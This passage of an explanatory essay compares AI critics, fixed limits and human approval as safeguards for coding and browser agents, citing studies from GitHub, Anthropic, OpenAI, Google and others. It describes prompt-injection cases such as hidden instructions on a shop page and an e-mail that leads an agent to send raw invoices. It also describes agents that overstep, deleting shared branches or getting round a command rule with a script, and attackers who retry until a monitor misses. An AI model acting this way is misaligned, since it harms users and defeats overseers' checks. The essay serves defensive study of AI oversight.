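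In the runs that Song paired, one GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews found together. Much of the mixed pair's lead may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also came from another company, fit that explanation. It scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, no better than Claude in a fresh session. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer only raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

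Song also measured how far the reviewers' findings overlapped, using the Jaccard index. For two sets of errors *A* and *B*, it divides the number of errors in both sets by the number in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Of the 85 different errors they found in total, 35 were found by both, an overlap of 41%. Across many pairs of sessions, the overlap also averaged about 41% between Claude and the outside models, compared with 52% between two fresh sessions of Claude.

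Two reviewers' findings may overlap less because the reviewers have different blind spots, or because one of them is weak. If one reviewer finds 40 errors and another finds only 20 of the same 40, the overlap is 50%, even though the second reviewer has added nothing. Claude's overlap with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found the fewest errors, was 36.5%. Its overlap with GPT-5.4 was 46.1%, fairly close to its overlap with itself. Comparing Claude with itself is essential because two sessions of one model also differ. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which models from two providers each found faults in a code change that the other missed. The paper does not attribute this result to the difference in provider, because neither model was run twice.

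Results also varied with the kind of material. On tutorials, every outside condition scored higher than every same-model one. On programs, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%, or 29.8% when it saw only the program, as Claude did. Many of an agent's actions are shell commands and short scripts, so the program results may be more relevant. Song also planted errors of context, where the work looks fine in isolation but would cause trouble in its real environment, and a critic of actions has to notice such errors. GPT-5.4 found 26% to 31% of them, while critics in the other conditions, including Google's models, found 9% to 18%.

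These results come from a single-author preprint that has not been formally peer reviewed, and the records behind it vary in quality. Song audited all 900 sessions and excluded 44. Thirty were from a same-model run in which 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so nobody could confirm that the findings were unedited model output. The other 14 were failed calls to outside models. The remaining same-model records contain no raw output to check them against.

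The headline figure also depends on which runs are combined. Mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Mixed pairs did better in every combination, but the scoring may have helped them. A program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found. When Song repeated the comparison on published data from another benchmark, the mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 points, with an interval that included zero. In all of these tests, the reviewers searched finished documents and code for mistakes and did not have to approve or block an action.

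### Rubber Duck and the missing comparison

In April 2026, GitHub added an experimental feature called Rubber Duck to its coding agent, Copilot (Help Net Security, *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review*). The feature has a model from another provider review the agent's work. If the user ran Copilot on a Claude model, GPT-5.4 reviewed the agent's plans, its more complex code changes, and its tests before they ran. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for sessions that run on GPT models and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5.

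Rubber Duck cannot block the main agent's actions. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, it can read the project but not change it, and the main agent decides what to do with its advice. The main agent also usually decides when to ask for advice, so an agent about to delete branches on a shared server could ignore Rubber Duck or never consult it. Rubber Duck is therefore relevant here only as a test of whether a model from another provider notices different faults.

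GitHub tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems from real projects. With GPT-5.4 as its reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between its own score and that of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's stronger model. If *s* is the share of problems solved, then

(*s*(Sonnet with reviewer) − *s*(Sonnet)) / (*s*(Opus) − *s*(Sonnet)) = 0.747.

A ratio like this can be large even when the gap is small, and GitHub's post does not give the three scores. Sonnet with Rubber Duck scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. Some of the problems the reviewer caught were serious. One was a new scheduler that would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

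GitHub changed several things at once. It gave Sonnet a reviewer, and that reviewer came from another company and may have been a stronger model than Sonnet. Running Sonnet with a second Sonnet as its reviewer would have shown how much any review helps. Running it with Opus as the reviewer would have shown whether a strong critic from Anthropic could do as well as GPT-5.4. GitHub reported neither run, so the 74.7% gives little evidence about the value of changing provider.

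In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's review pipeline flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and experienced software engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests check for details that the task never mentions, and others pass incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

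Broken tasks don't necessarily favour Rubber Duck, because a task that no model can pass lowers all three scores equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. But a 3.8% gain on a subset of problems is small, and luck on tasks with unstated requirements could explain some of it.

### The same comparison with controls

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the latter run in Codex, each drafted solutions to 116 recent programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer could not run the code. It returned either the original program or a corrected version, and hidden tests determined whether that program worked.

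| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts by 18 points, but GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised it by 13, so using an outside reviewer added only five points. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked.

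In the same table, 204 of 232 final programs passed (87.9%) when a model reviewed its own drafts, and 200 of 232 passed (86.2%) when it reviewed the other model's. Song's and GitHub's experiments don't allow this comparison. Each model writes and reviews equally often in both totals, so differences in their general ability should largely cancel out, and the totals show no benefit from using a reviewer from another provider. The choice of reviewer mattered more, with 210 programs passing after Claude's reviews and 194 after GPT-5.5's.

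A defender of outside critics can fairly object that these reviewers rewrote the work, while a critic of actions can only block them. If GPT-5.5 had only vetoed 13 good programs, the result would have been some needless retries. A developer can also restrict a reviewer's power to overrule. In one test in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), models reviewed 96 correct proposals and 96 that broke a rule. Limiting the reviewer's authority stopped a Qwen model from spoiling eight correct proposals, but also from repairing two faulty ones. The same limit stopped a Mistral model from spoiling five and prevented no repairs.

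Changing provider also helps little if all the available models are bad at judging work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had models judge finished code without knowing who wrote it, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Reliable outside verdicts did help. Agents working alone completed 51% of chains of 20 consecutive requests, compared with 59% when the researchers told them after each failure that the work was wrong and allowed one repair. Those verdicts came from hidden tests, which an agent's critic does not normally have.

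### Whether a weaker critic can check a stronger agent

Customers who want a critic from another provider may not find one as strong as their agent, or may not want to pay for one that strong at every step. Whether a weaker critic is good enough probably depends on what it has to do.

The most encouraging result comes from *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models wrote mathematics questions, answered them and criticised one another's answers. GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly. But as a critic it agreed 95.3% of the time with GPT-5.4, whose judgements were treated as correct. Across all eight models, agreement ranged from 88% to 96%. Marro and colleagues' explanation is that pointing to one wrong step is easier than producing a whole solution.

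A critic with a high agreement rate can still miss many errors. If most of the answers are right, a critic that accepts nearly everything will agree with the truth most of the time. Mathematics also suits weak critics because a single counterexample can settle a dispute, whereas nothing comparable can prove whether a user meant to authorise a deletion.

The same study contains some evidence for outside critics. Each model wrote 44 questions with its own answers, and other models then looked for faults in them. GPT-3.5 passed 35 of its own questions in which another model found a fault, and Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, passed 29. But many of the other models were stronger than these two, and no model found a fault in the questions by the top models, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. A fault that every model missed would not show up in these counts.

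Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer in Song's experiment, had the different task of searching a whole document without being told where to look. When it had the user's request, 35% of its findings matched planted errors, the highest share of any condition, but it found only 20% of the errors, the lowest share. Its main fault was missing errors, which is more dangerous in a critic of actions than raising false alarms.

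Checking an action falls between these two tasks. The critic has only one short command to judge, but nobody tells it what might be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that weaker models are also worse at working out what the user wanted. A cheap outside critic might therefore stop an agent from sending passwords to a stranger, but miss an agent that takes "clean up old branches" to include branches on the shared server.

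### Disagreement as a warning signal

A second model can be useful even if nobody asks for its opinion. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprised one model is by another's answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that expects 1941 will give "1942" a low probability. For a question *x* and an answer of *T* tokens *y*₁, …, *y*_T, the measure is

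CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1})),

where *p* is the second model's probability for each token, given the question and the answer so far. CMP stands for cross-model perplexity. If the second model gives every token a probability of one half, CMP is 2. If it gives each a probability of 1%, CMP is 100.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, CMP separated right answers from wrong ones with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty (chance is 0.5). This difference matters because a model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal the errors it makes confidently. On this test, CMP's performance did not depend on the second model being much more accurate than the first, which gives some support to the idea that models from different developers make different confident mistakes. On TriviaQA, where models must recall facts without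 a list of options, a stronger second model helped.

Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct worked badly, with an AUROC of 0.52 on MMLU. Having it answer the question independently and comparing the two answers worked as well as CMP on MMLU and far better on arithmetic problems (0.90 against 0.62), but this takes more computation. For an agent, the equivalent would be to have a second model propose its own next action and to alert the user if the two proposals differ.

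These results may not carry over to current agents. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by today's standards, and they answered questions with known answers. Gorbett and Jana did not test a second model weaker than the first. The signal also fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Actions are harder to check this way because a task can usually be done in several acceptable ways, and an unusual command would look suspicious even if it were harmless. Calculating CMP also requires the second model's probabilities for text it did not write, which a provider may not offer.

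### What a second provider costs

Xiang and colleagues report how much a review adds to cost and time. GPT-5.5 alone cost $0.19 and took 39 seconds per problem. The total rose to $0.31 and 68 seconds when it reviewed its own draft, and to $0.44 and 112 seconds when Claude reviewed the draft. For Claude's drafts, an outside review was slightly cheaper and faster than a self-review. The extra cost depends on which model does the reviewing, and a second provider is not always more expensive. But Claude alone passed more tests than GPT-5.5 with Claude's help, at about half the price, so a customer who can use the stronger model may do better to make it the agent.

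Supporters reply that an outside critic does not have to check every action. GitHub designed Rubber Duck to be used sparingly. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of Codex, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached the critic. A customer could send those, or only the irreversible ones, to a second company.

A critic from a second provider reads commands and conversation that can contain customer names, source code or passwords, so the user must trust two companies with confidential material. One way to limit this exposure is to send the critic very little, as Google does with Chrome's critic, though a critic with less information may miss more. Another is to run a model with publicly available weights on the user's own machines, which keeps the data in-house, but the critic may be weaker.

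An outside critic may also know less about the agent's software. Song's outside reviewers raised 1,995 false alarms, of which 187 came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, according to a keyword count. In 136 of those, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool connected with Claude did not exist. If a critic of actions made the same mistake, it would block a legitimate action. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the critic a current description of the agent's tools, but they must then update it as another company changes its product.

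The most practical reply is to keep the same-provider critic and add one from another provider. Song's results also favour this arrangement. If either critic can block an action, the false alarms add up, so in the earlier invented example two such critics would block up to 100 harmless actions instead of about 50. The second critic might also stop the two harmful actions that the first one let through, but its average miss rate isn't enough to predict how it would handle those particular cases.

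### The missing test on live actions

No published experiment appears to compare a critic from the agent's own provider with one from another provider on live actions. The nearest work is *RAIL Guard* (2026), which compared kinds of safety check on tool calls by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The results depended on the agent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved significantly only when each action was checked before it ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out unsafe actions least often, at 2.4%, when the check covered only its text, compared with 6.8% when its actions were checked in advance.

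Xiang and colleagues' design would suit the missing test of whether the critic's provider matters. Researchers could record harmful and harmless tool calls from two companies' agents, then have a critic from each company judge all of them. This would separate the effect of a stronger critic from that of a different provider, and would measure false blocks as well as misses. The *RAIL Guard* results are a good reason to include more than one agent, because a critic that works well with one may add little to another.

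## The view that fixed limits and human approval should carry the load

An AI critic can wrongly allow a dangerous action, whichever company supplies it. Some security engineers therefore conclude that a critic should not be the main defence against serious harm. They would use ordinary software to make the worst actions impossible and require a person's approval for the most serious of the remaining ones. A critic could still review the rest.

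Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in application security, because attackers go looking for the other 1%. Suppose a critic misses a share *m* of attacks and an attacker can try *n* times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

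If a critic misses 1% of attacks, an attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real ones aren't, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better. But if software prevents the agent from connecting to the attacker's server at all, the number of attempts makes no difference.

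The argument is weaker for overeager actions, since an overeager agent isn't searching for gaps in the critic. Fixed limits can still help with these actions. An agent without the password to the production database can't delete it, however it interprets the user's request.

OpenAI (2026) describes the limits it sets on its own employees' use of Codex. In addition to the sandbox, a network policy lets the agent reach expected sites, blocks others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Other rules match the opening words of a command, so the agent can list pull requests without approval but may have to stop before running a command on a list of dangerous ones. Administrators can impose requirements that users cannot override. A company could write a rule that holds every command for deleting branches on a shared server. But an agent could get past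 that rule by putting the same deletion inside a script, so withholding the credential for the server is a stronger limit.

### Chrome's limits, and which of them are models

Google built several limits into Chrome's agent alongside its critic. The limits apply to origins, which are roughly websites identified by their addresses. In the earlier example, a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and the shop's page contains hidden instructions.

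Parker describes two sets of origins that Chrome is designed to keep for each session. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may read, click and type on pages from the read-writable set, which would include the shop. The browser doesn't show the agent content from any other origin, so the agent never sees an advertisement that another company has embedded in the shop's page. The agent can't follow the hidden instructions if they tell it to paste the user's details into a form on an unrelated site, because that site is not in the read-writable set. Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set.

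An agent could also leak information by opening a web address. If the address has a copied password at the end, whoever runs the site receives the password. Chrome therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

Other limits involve the user. Chrome checks a list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, and the agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens any of them. It also needs confirmation before Chrome signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot read directly. Parker says that before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the last step.

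| Limit | What makes the decision |
|---|---|
| Sites the agent may use | A variant of the critic judges new sites, and the browser enforces the result |
| Addresses written by the model | A fixed check |
| Banking and medical sites | A fixed list, then the user |
| Purchases, payments and messages | Probably a model that recognises the action, then the user |

The last row is uncertain because Parker says only that a mixture of fixed and model-based checks triggers these confirmations. But he discusses this check's accuracy alongside the accuracy of Google's safety classifiers, and recognising every payment page on the web would be hard without a model. If a model does this and misses a page, the user isn't asked to confirm the payment.

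Chrome's protection is less fixed than it first appears, because a model decides where to draw the boundary. A fixed boundary still helps, though. If the model wrongly allows one site, the agent can act on that site but not on every other site where the user is signed in.

### CaMeL and the price of isolation

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that partly inspired Chrome's critic, is stricter. In an example from Willison, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last e-mail and send him a meeting reminder. A planning model, given only this request, writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail to extract the address. An attacker who wrote the e-mail can't add a step to the program, but might get the second model to return the wrong address. To guard against this, the software that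 runs the program records where each value came from. The address came from an e-mail, so it is untrusted, and the policy allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't already on the user's trusted list, the software can ask the user.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the general rule for systems of this kind. Every piece of data has a label, such as T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). Let ℓ be the label of the context in which the agent chose an action, and ℓᵢ the label of the action's *i*th input. The policy sets a limit for each, π and πᵢ. The action complies only if

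ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every input *i*,

where ⊑ means "no more restricted than". Bob's address has the label U, the policy requires T, and U is more restricted than T, so the message doesn't go out automatically. No model takes part in this comparison, although people have to label the data sources correctly and write sensible policies.

The agent completes fewer tasks under this design. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it struggles when the next step depends on what an e-mail or a web page contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to specialised ones. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The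 study switched off the policies on data, so these figures measure the effect of the isolation alone.

Developers of rival systems report larger losses in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model when CaMeL's policy checks were off. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but far fewer tasks succeeded. Isolation is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The system in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its planner couldn't see the screen, so it had to prepare for every likely state in advance. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared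 with about four for tasks that use structured tools.

How much CaMeL helps depends heavily on the model. In a separate test of prompt injection by Peters-Gill and colleagues, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still work. That is the best reason to use a structural defence, but a test with a fixed set of attacks can't measure how much the defence would help against adapted ones.

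The attacks that still got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent would put untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think the usual comparison is unfair to fixed rules. Earlier studies found that such rules reduce task completion by up to 30% on a standard test, but they compared a rule-bound agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that, in practice, would ask for approval before every consequential action. If a person can approve actions that break a rule, the rules let the agent ask less often. Adding labels and policies to a simple agent reduced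 approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. An agent that also knew the rules and planned around them needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier design.

Users get fewer approval requests partly because they are asked about the data instead of each action. If an e-mail contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. But the user then has to notice anything malicious in the e-mail, and one careless answer allows all ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals assuming that the user would grant them, so their results show how often users would have to answer but not how well they would judge the requests.

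### How people answer approval prompts

Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. In the earlier example, with 20 harmful actions in 10,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%.

Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code have written their own rules to allow shell commands, and many of these rules permit any Python program. The strictness of fixed rules depends on who writes them, and tired users tend to write loose ones.

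Even an alert user would find some prompts hard to answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

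Anthropic then tested people directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

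The overlap between the two shows what a person would have added to the critic.

| | Critic blocked | Critic allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the critic could have stopped the command, 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%) would have failed, barely more than with the critic alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the critic blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so in this study people were weakest where the critic most needed help. This comparison is rough because the 5% represents only six commands.

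Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this kind of fatigue by assuming that each question uses up some of a reviewer's attention. In that model, asking about every risky action can be less safe than asking about fewer. The result doesn't come from a study of people, but Anthropic's figures fit it. Fewer prompts alone probably won't fix the problem, though, because even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

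There are good reasons not to take 13.6% as the rate for developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to support making that product the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and may have assumed that nothing in it could do real damage. Anthropic also swapped in clearly dangerous commands, which may be easier for a critic to recognise than an overeager action that resembles the task, so auto mode's 89% shouldn't be read as its catch rate in ordinary work either. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in this study, so the comparison covers only one of the two error rates.

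### The flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but its sample was selective. It included only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level tested.

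These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. Users also chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

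The grading may also make auto mode look safer than it is. Auto mode's critic fails mostly by inferring consent that the user never gave. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record some of those failures as harm the user asked for. Having people grade a sample of the sessions would help settle this, but Anthropic does not report doing so.

### Clearer questions and standing rules

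People did much better in an independent study, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant as it attempted 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or posting publicly that the user was away. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

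Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the gap. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some of the actions were matters of taste. For example, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad that it did.

In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and sent the participants all seven that overreached, along with three that the tasks required. The participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions and approved the rest. A critic that blocked all ten actions itself would have stopped all the overreach, but it would also have blocked the three required actions.

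The most awkward result for people who favour fixed limits comes from Yan's third group, who set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who approved each action. They could have chosen "never", but 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The comparison is less secure because Yan assigned some participants to this group after the randomised recruitment had ended. Still, it suggests that fixed limits need good defaults from developers or administrators, because users may not set firm ones themselves.

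Better approval prompts can help too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. A display that connected those steps to the consequence of the pending action reduced it to 24.2%, although the difference between these two results could be due to chance. The display also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Spending half a minute on a payment is reasonable, but spending that long on each of hundreds of shell commands a day is not.

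### Permitted actions that the user did not mean

The main example from Hossain and colleagues also shows where simple rules fail. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a rule that checks only those things allows the agent to send it.

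Software that tracks where the file's contents came from can catch this. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, which detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they used it to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But the user in this example had stated the restriction, whereas nobody had told the agent cleaning up old branches to leave the shared server alone. A rule can prohibit all deletions on the server, or hold each one for approval, but it can't identify which branches the user meant. Likewise, Chrome's origin sets can keep an agent on the shop's site but can't check whether it has chosen the right shirt.

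Even limits that sound absolute can depend on this sort of judgement. A user can't get past one of Anthropic's hard denials without leaving auto mode or running the command personally. But the critic still has to detect that a command would send out a secret before it can block that command.

Both companies still want extra care with the most serious actions. OpenAI's principle for Codex is that everyday low-risk actions should be easy and higher-risk ones should stop for review. In its own setup, however, the reviewer is often the critic, which can approve even a high-risk action if it judges that the user has clearly authorised it. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its study suggests that an ordinary permission prompt is a poor way to do so.

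Reviewing a whole plan may work better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, and it lists reviewing plans before they run as one alternative to simple approve-or-reject prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests to run a single action. People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. Still, an engineer who reads the full plan for a database change on a system they know has a much better chance of spotting a mistake than a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic's study did not test that kind of review.

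## Whether models from different providers make the same mistakes

In Anthropic's study of human approvers, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. A critic from another provider might have caught more, but a second critic adds no safety if it always misses the same actions as the first.

Suppose one critic misses a share *a* of harmful actions, another misses a share *b*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

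*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The product *ab* is the share of harmful actions both critics would miss if their errors were independent, and the rest comes from correlated errors. If each critic misses 10% of 1,000 harmful actions, they miss 10 of the same actions when *r* is 0, 55 when *r* is 0.5, and 100 when *r* is 1. If the two miss rates differ, *r* can't reach 1, because the critics can't jointly miss more actions than the better one misses alone.

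A second critic can be worth having even if its errors are fairly correlated with the first critic's. At a correlation of *r* = 0.5, it still stops 45 of the 100 harmful actions that the first lets through. But a second model from the agent's own provider might stop nearly as many. The case for changing provider depends on *r* being clearly lower between models from different companies than between models from the same company.

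### Any one critic, a majority, or a person

The benefit also depends on how the software combines the verdicts. The table assumes that each critic misses 10% of harmful actions and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, and that the critics' errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful actions let through, per 1,000 | Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 100 | 50 |
| Two critics, either may block | 10 | 100 |
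| Three critics, any may block | 1 | 149 |
| Three critics, the majority decides | 28 | fewer than 1 |
| Two critics, a person settles disagreements | 10, plus any the person approves out of 180 | fewer than 1, plus any the person refuses out of about 100 |

If any of three critics may block an action, a harmful one gets through only when all three miss it, with probability *a*³, or 0.1%. Under majority rule, it gets through when at least two miss it, with probability 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³, or 2.8%. Majority voting almost eliminates false blocks, so it suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid interruptions, while one who is more worried about a deleted database would let any critic block and accept three times as many false blocks as a single critic produces.

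Sending disagreements to a person beats using a single critic only if the person refuses at least half of the 180 harmful actions. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, about 166 harmful actions would get through, compared with the 100 that one critic misses. Yan's participants refused 53.9% of the overreaching actions that a model had escalated to them. At that rate, about 93 would get through.

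Correlated errors let more harmful actions through. With two critics and *r* = 0.5, the number rises from the 10 in the table to 55. Correlation also reduces false blocks when either critic can block an action, because two critics that raise the same false alarms together block fewer harmless actions than two that raise different ones.

In practice, adding reviewers tends to increase false alarms. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents on a financial review task. With the three models that missed hidden defects alone, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects. But the team raised more false alarms with every model, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out if missed defects and false alarms counted equally. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught every defect alone, while its team missed two and added 15 false alarms. The teams also used more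 than twice as many tokens.

Asking one model the same question several times is the cheapest way to get more verdicts, and it gives an idea of how strongly errors can correlate. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model reviewed records of agents' work, some of which ended with an invented claim in the agent's reply. A vote among repeated samples missed 42 of these flawed records. In 32 of the 42, no sample raised an alarm, so no voting rule could have caught them. Flagging a record whenever any sample raised an alarm increased the share caught to 36%, with false alarms on 2% of sound records.

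### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes, covering more than 350 models. It includes 71 models from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both leaderboards record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

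When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what makes two models agree on their errors. Coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points to the agreement rate on Helm and 6.6 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company. According to the published coefficients, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points. A customer who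 picks the best model from each of two companies therefore gets models whose errors are more likely to coincide than those of two average models.

Models from different companies may still be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

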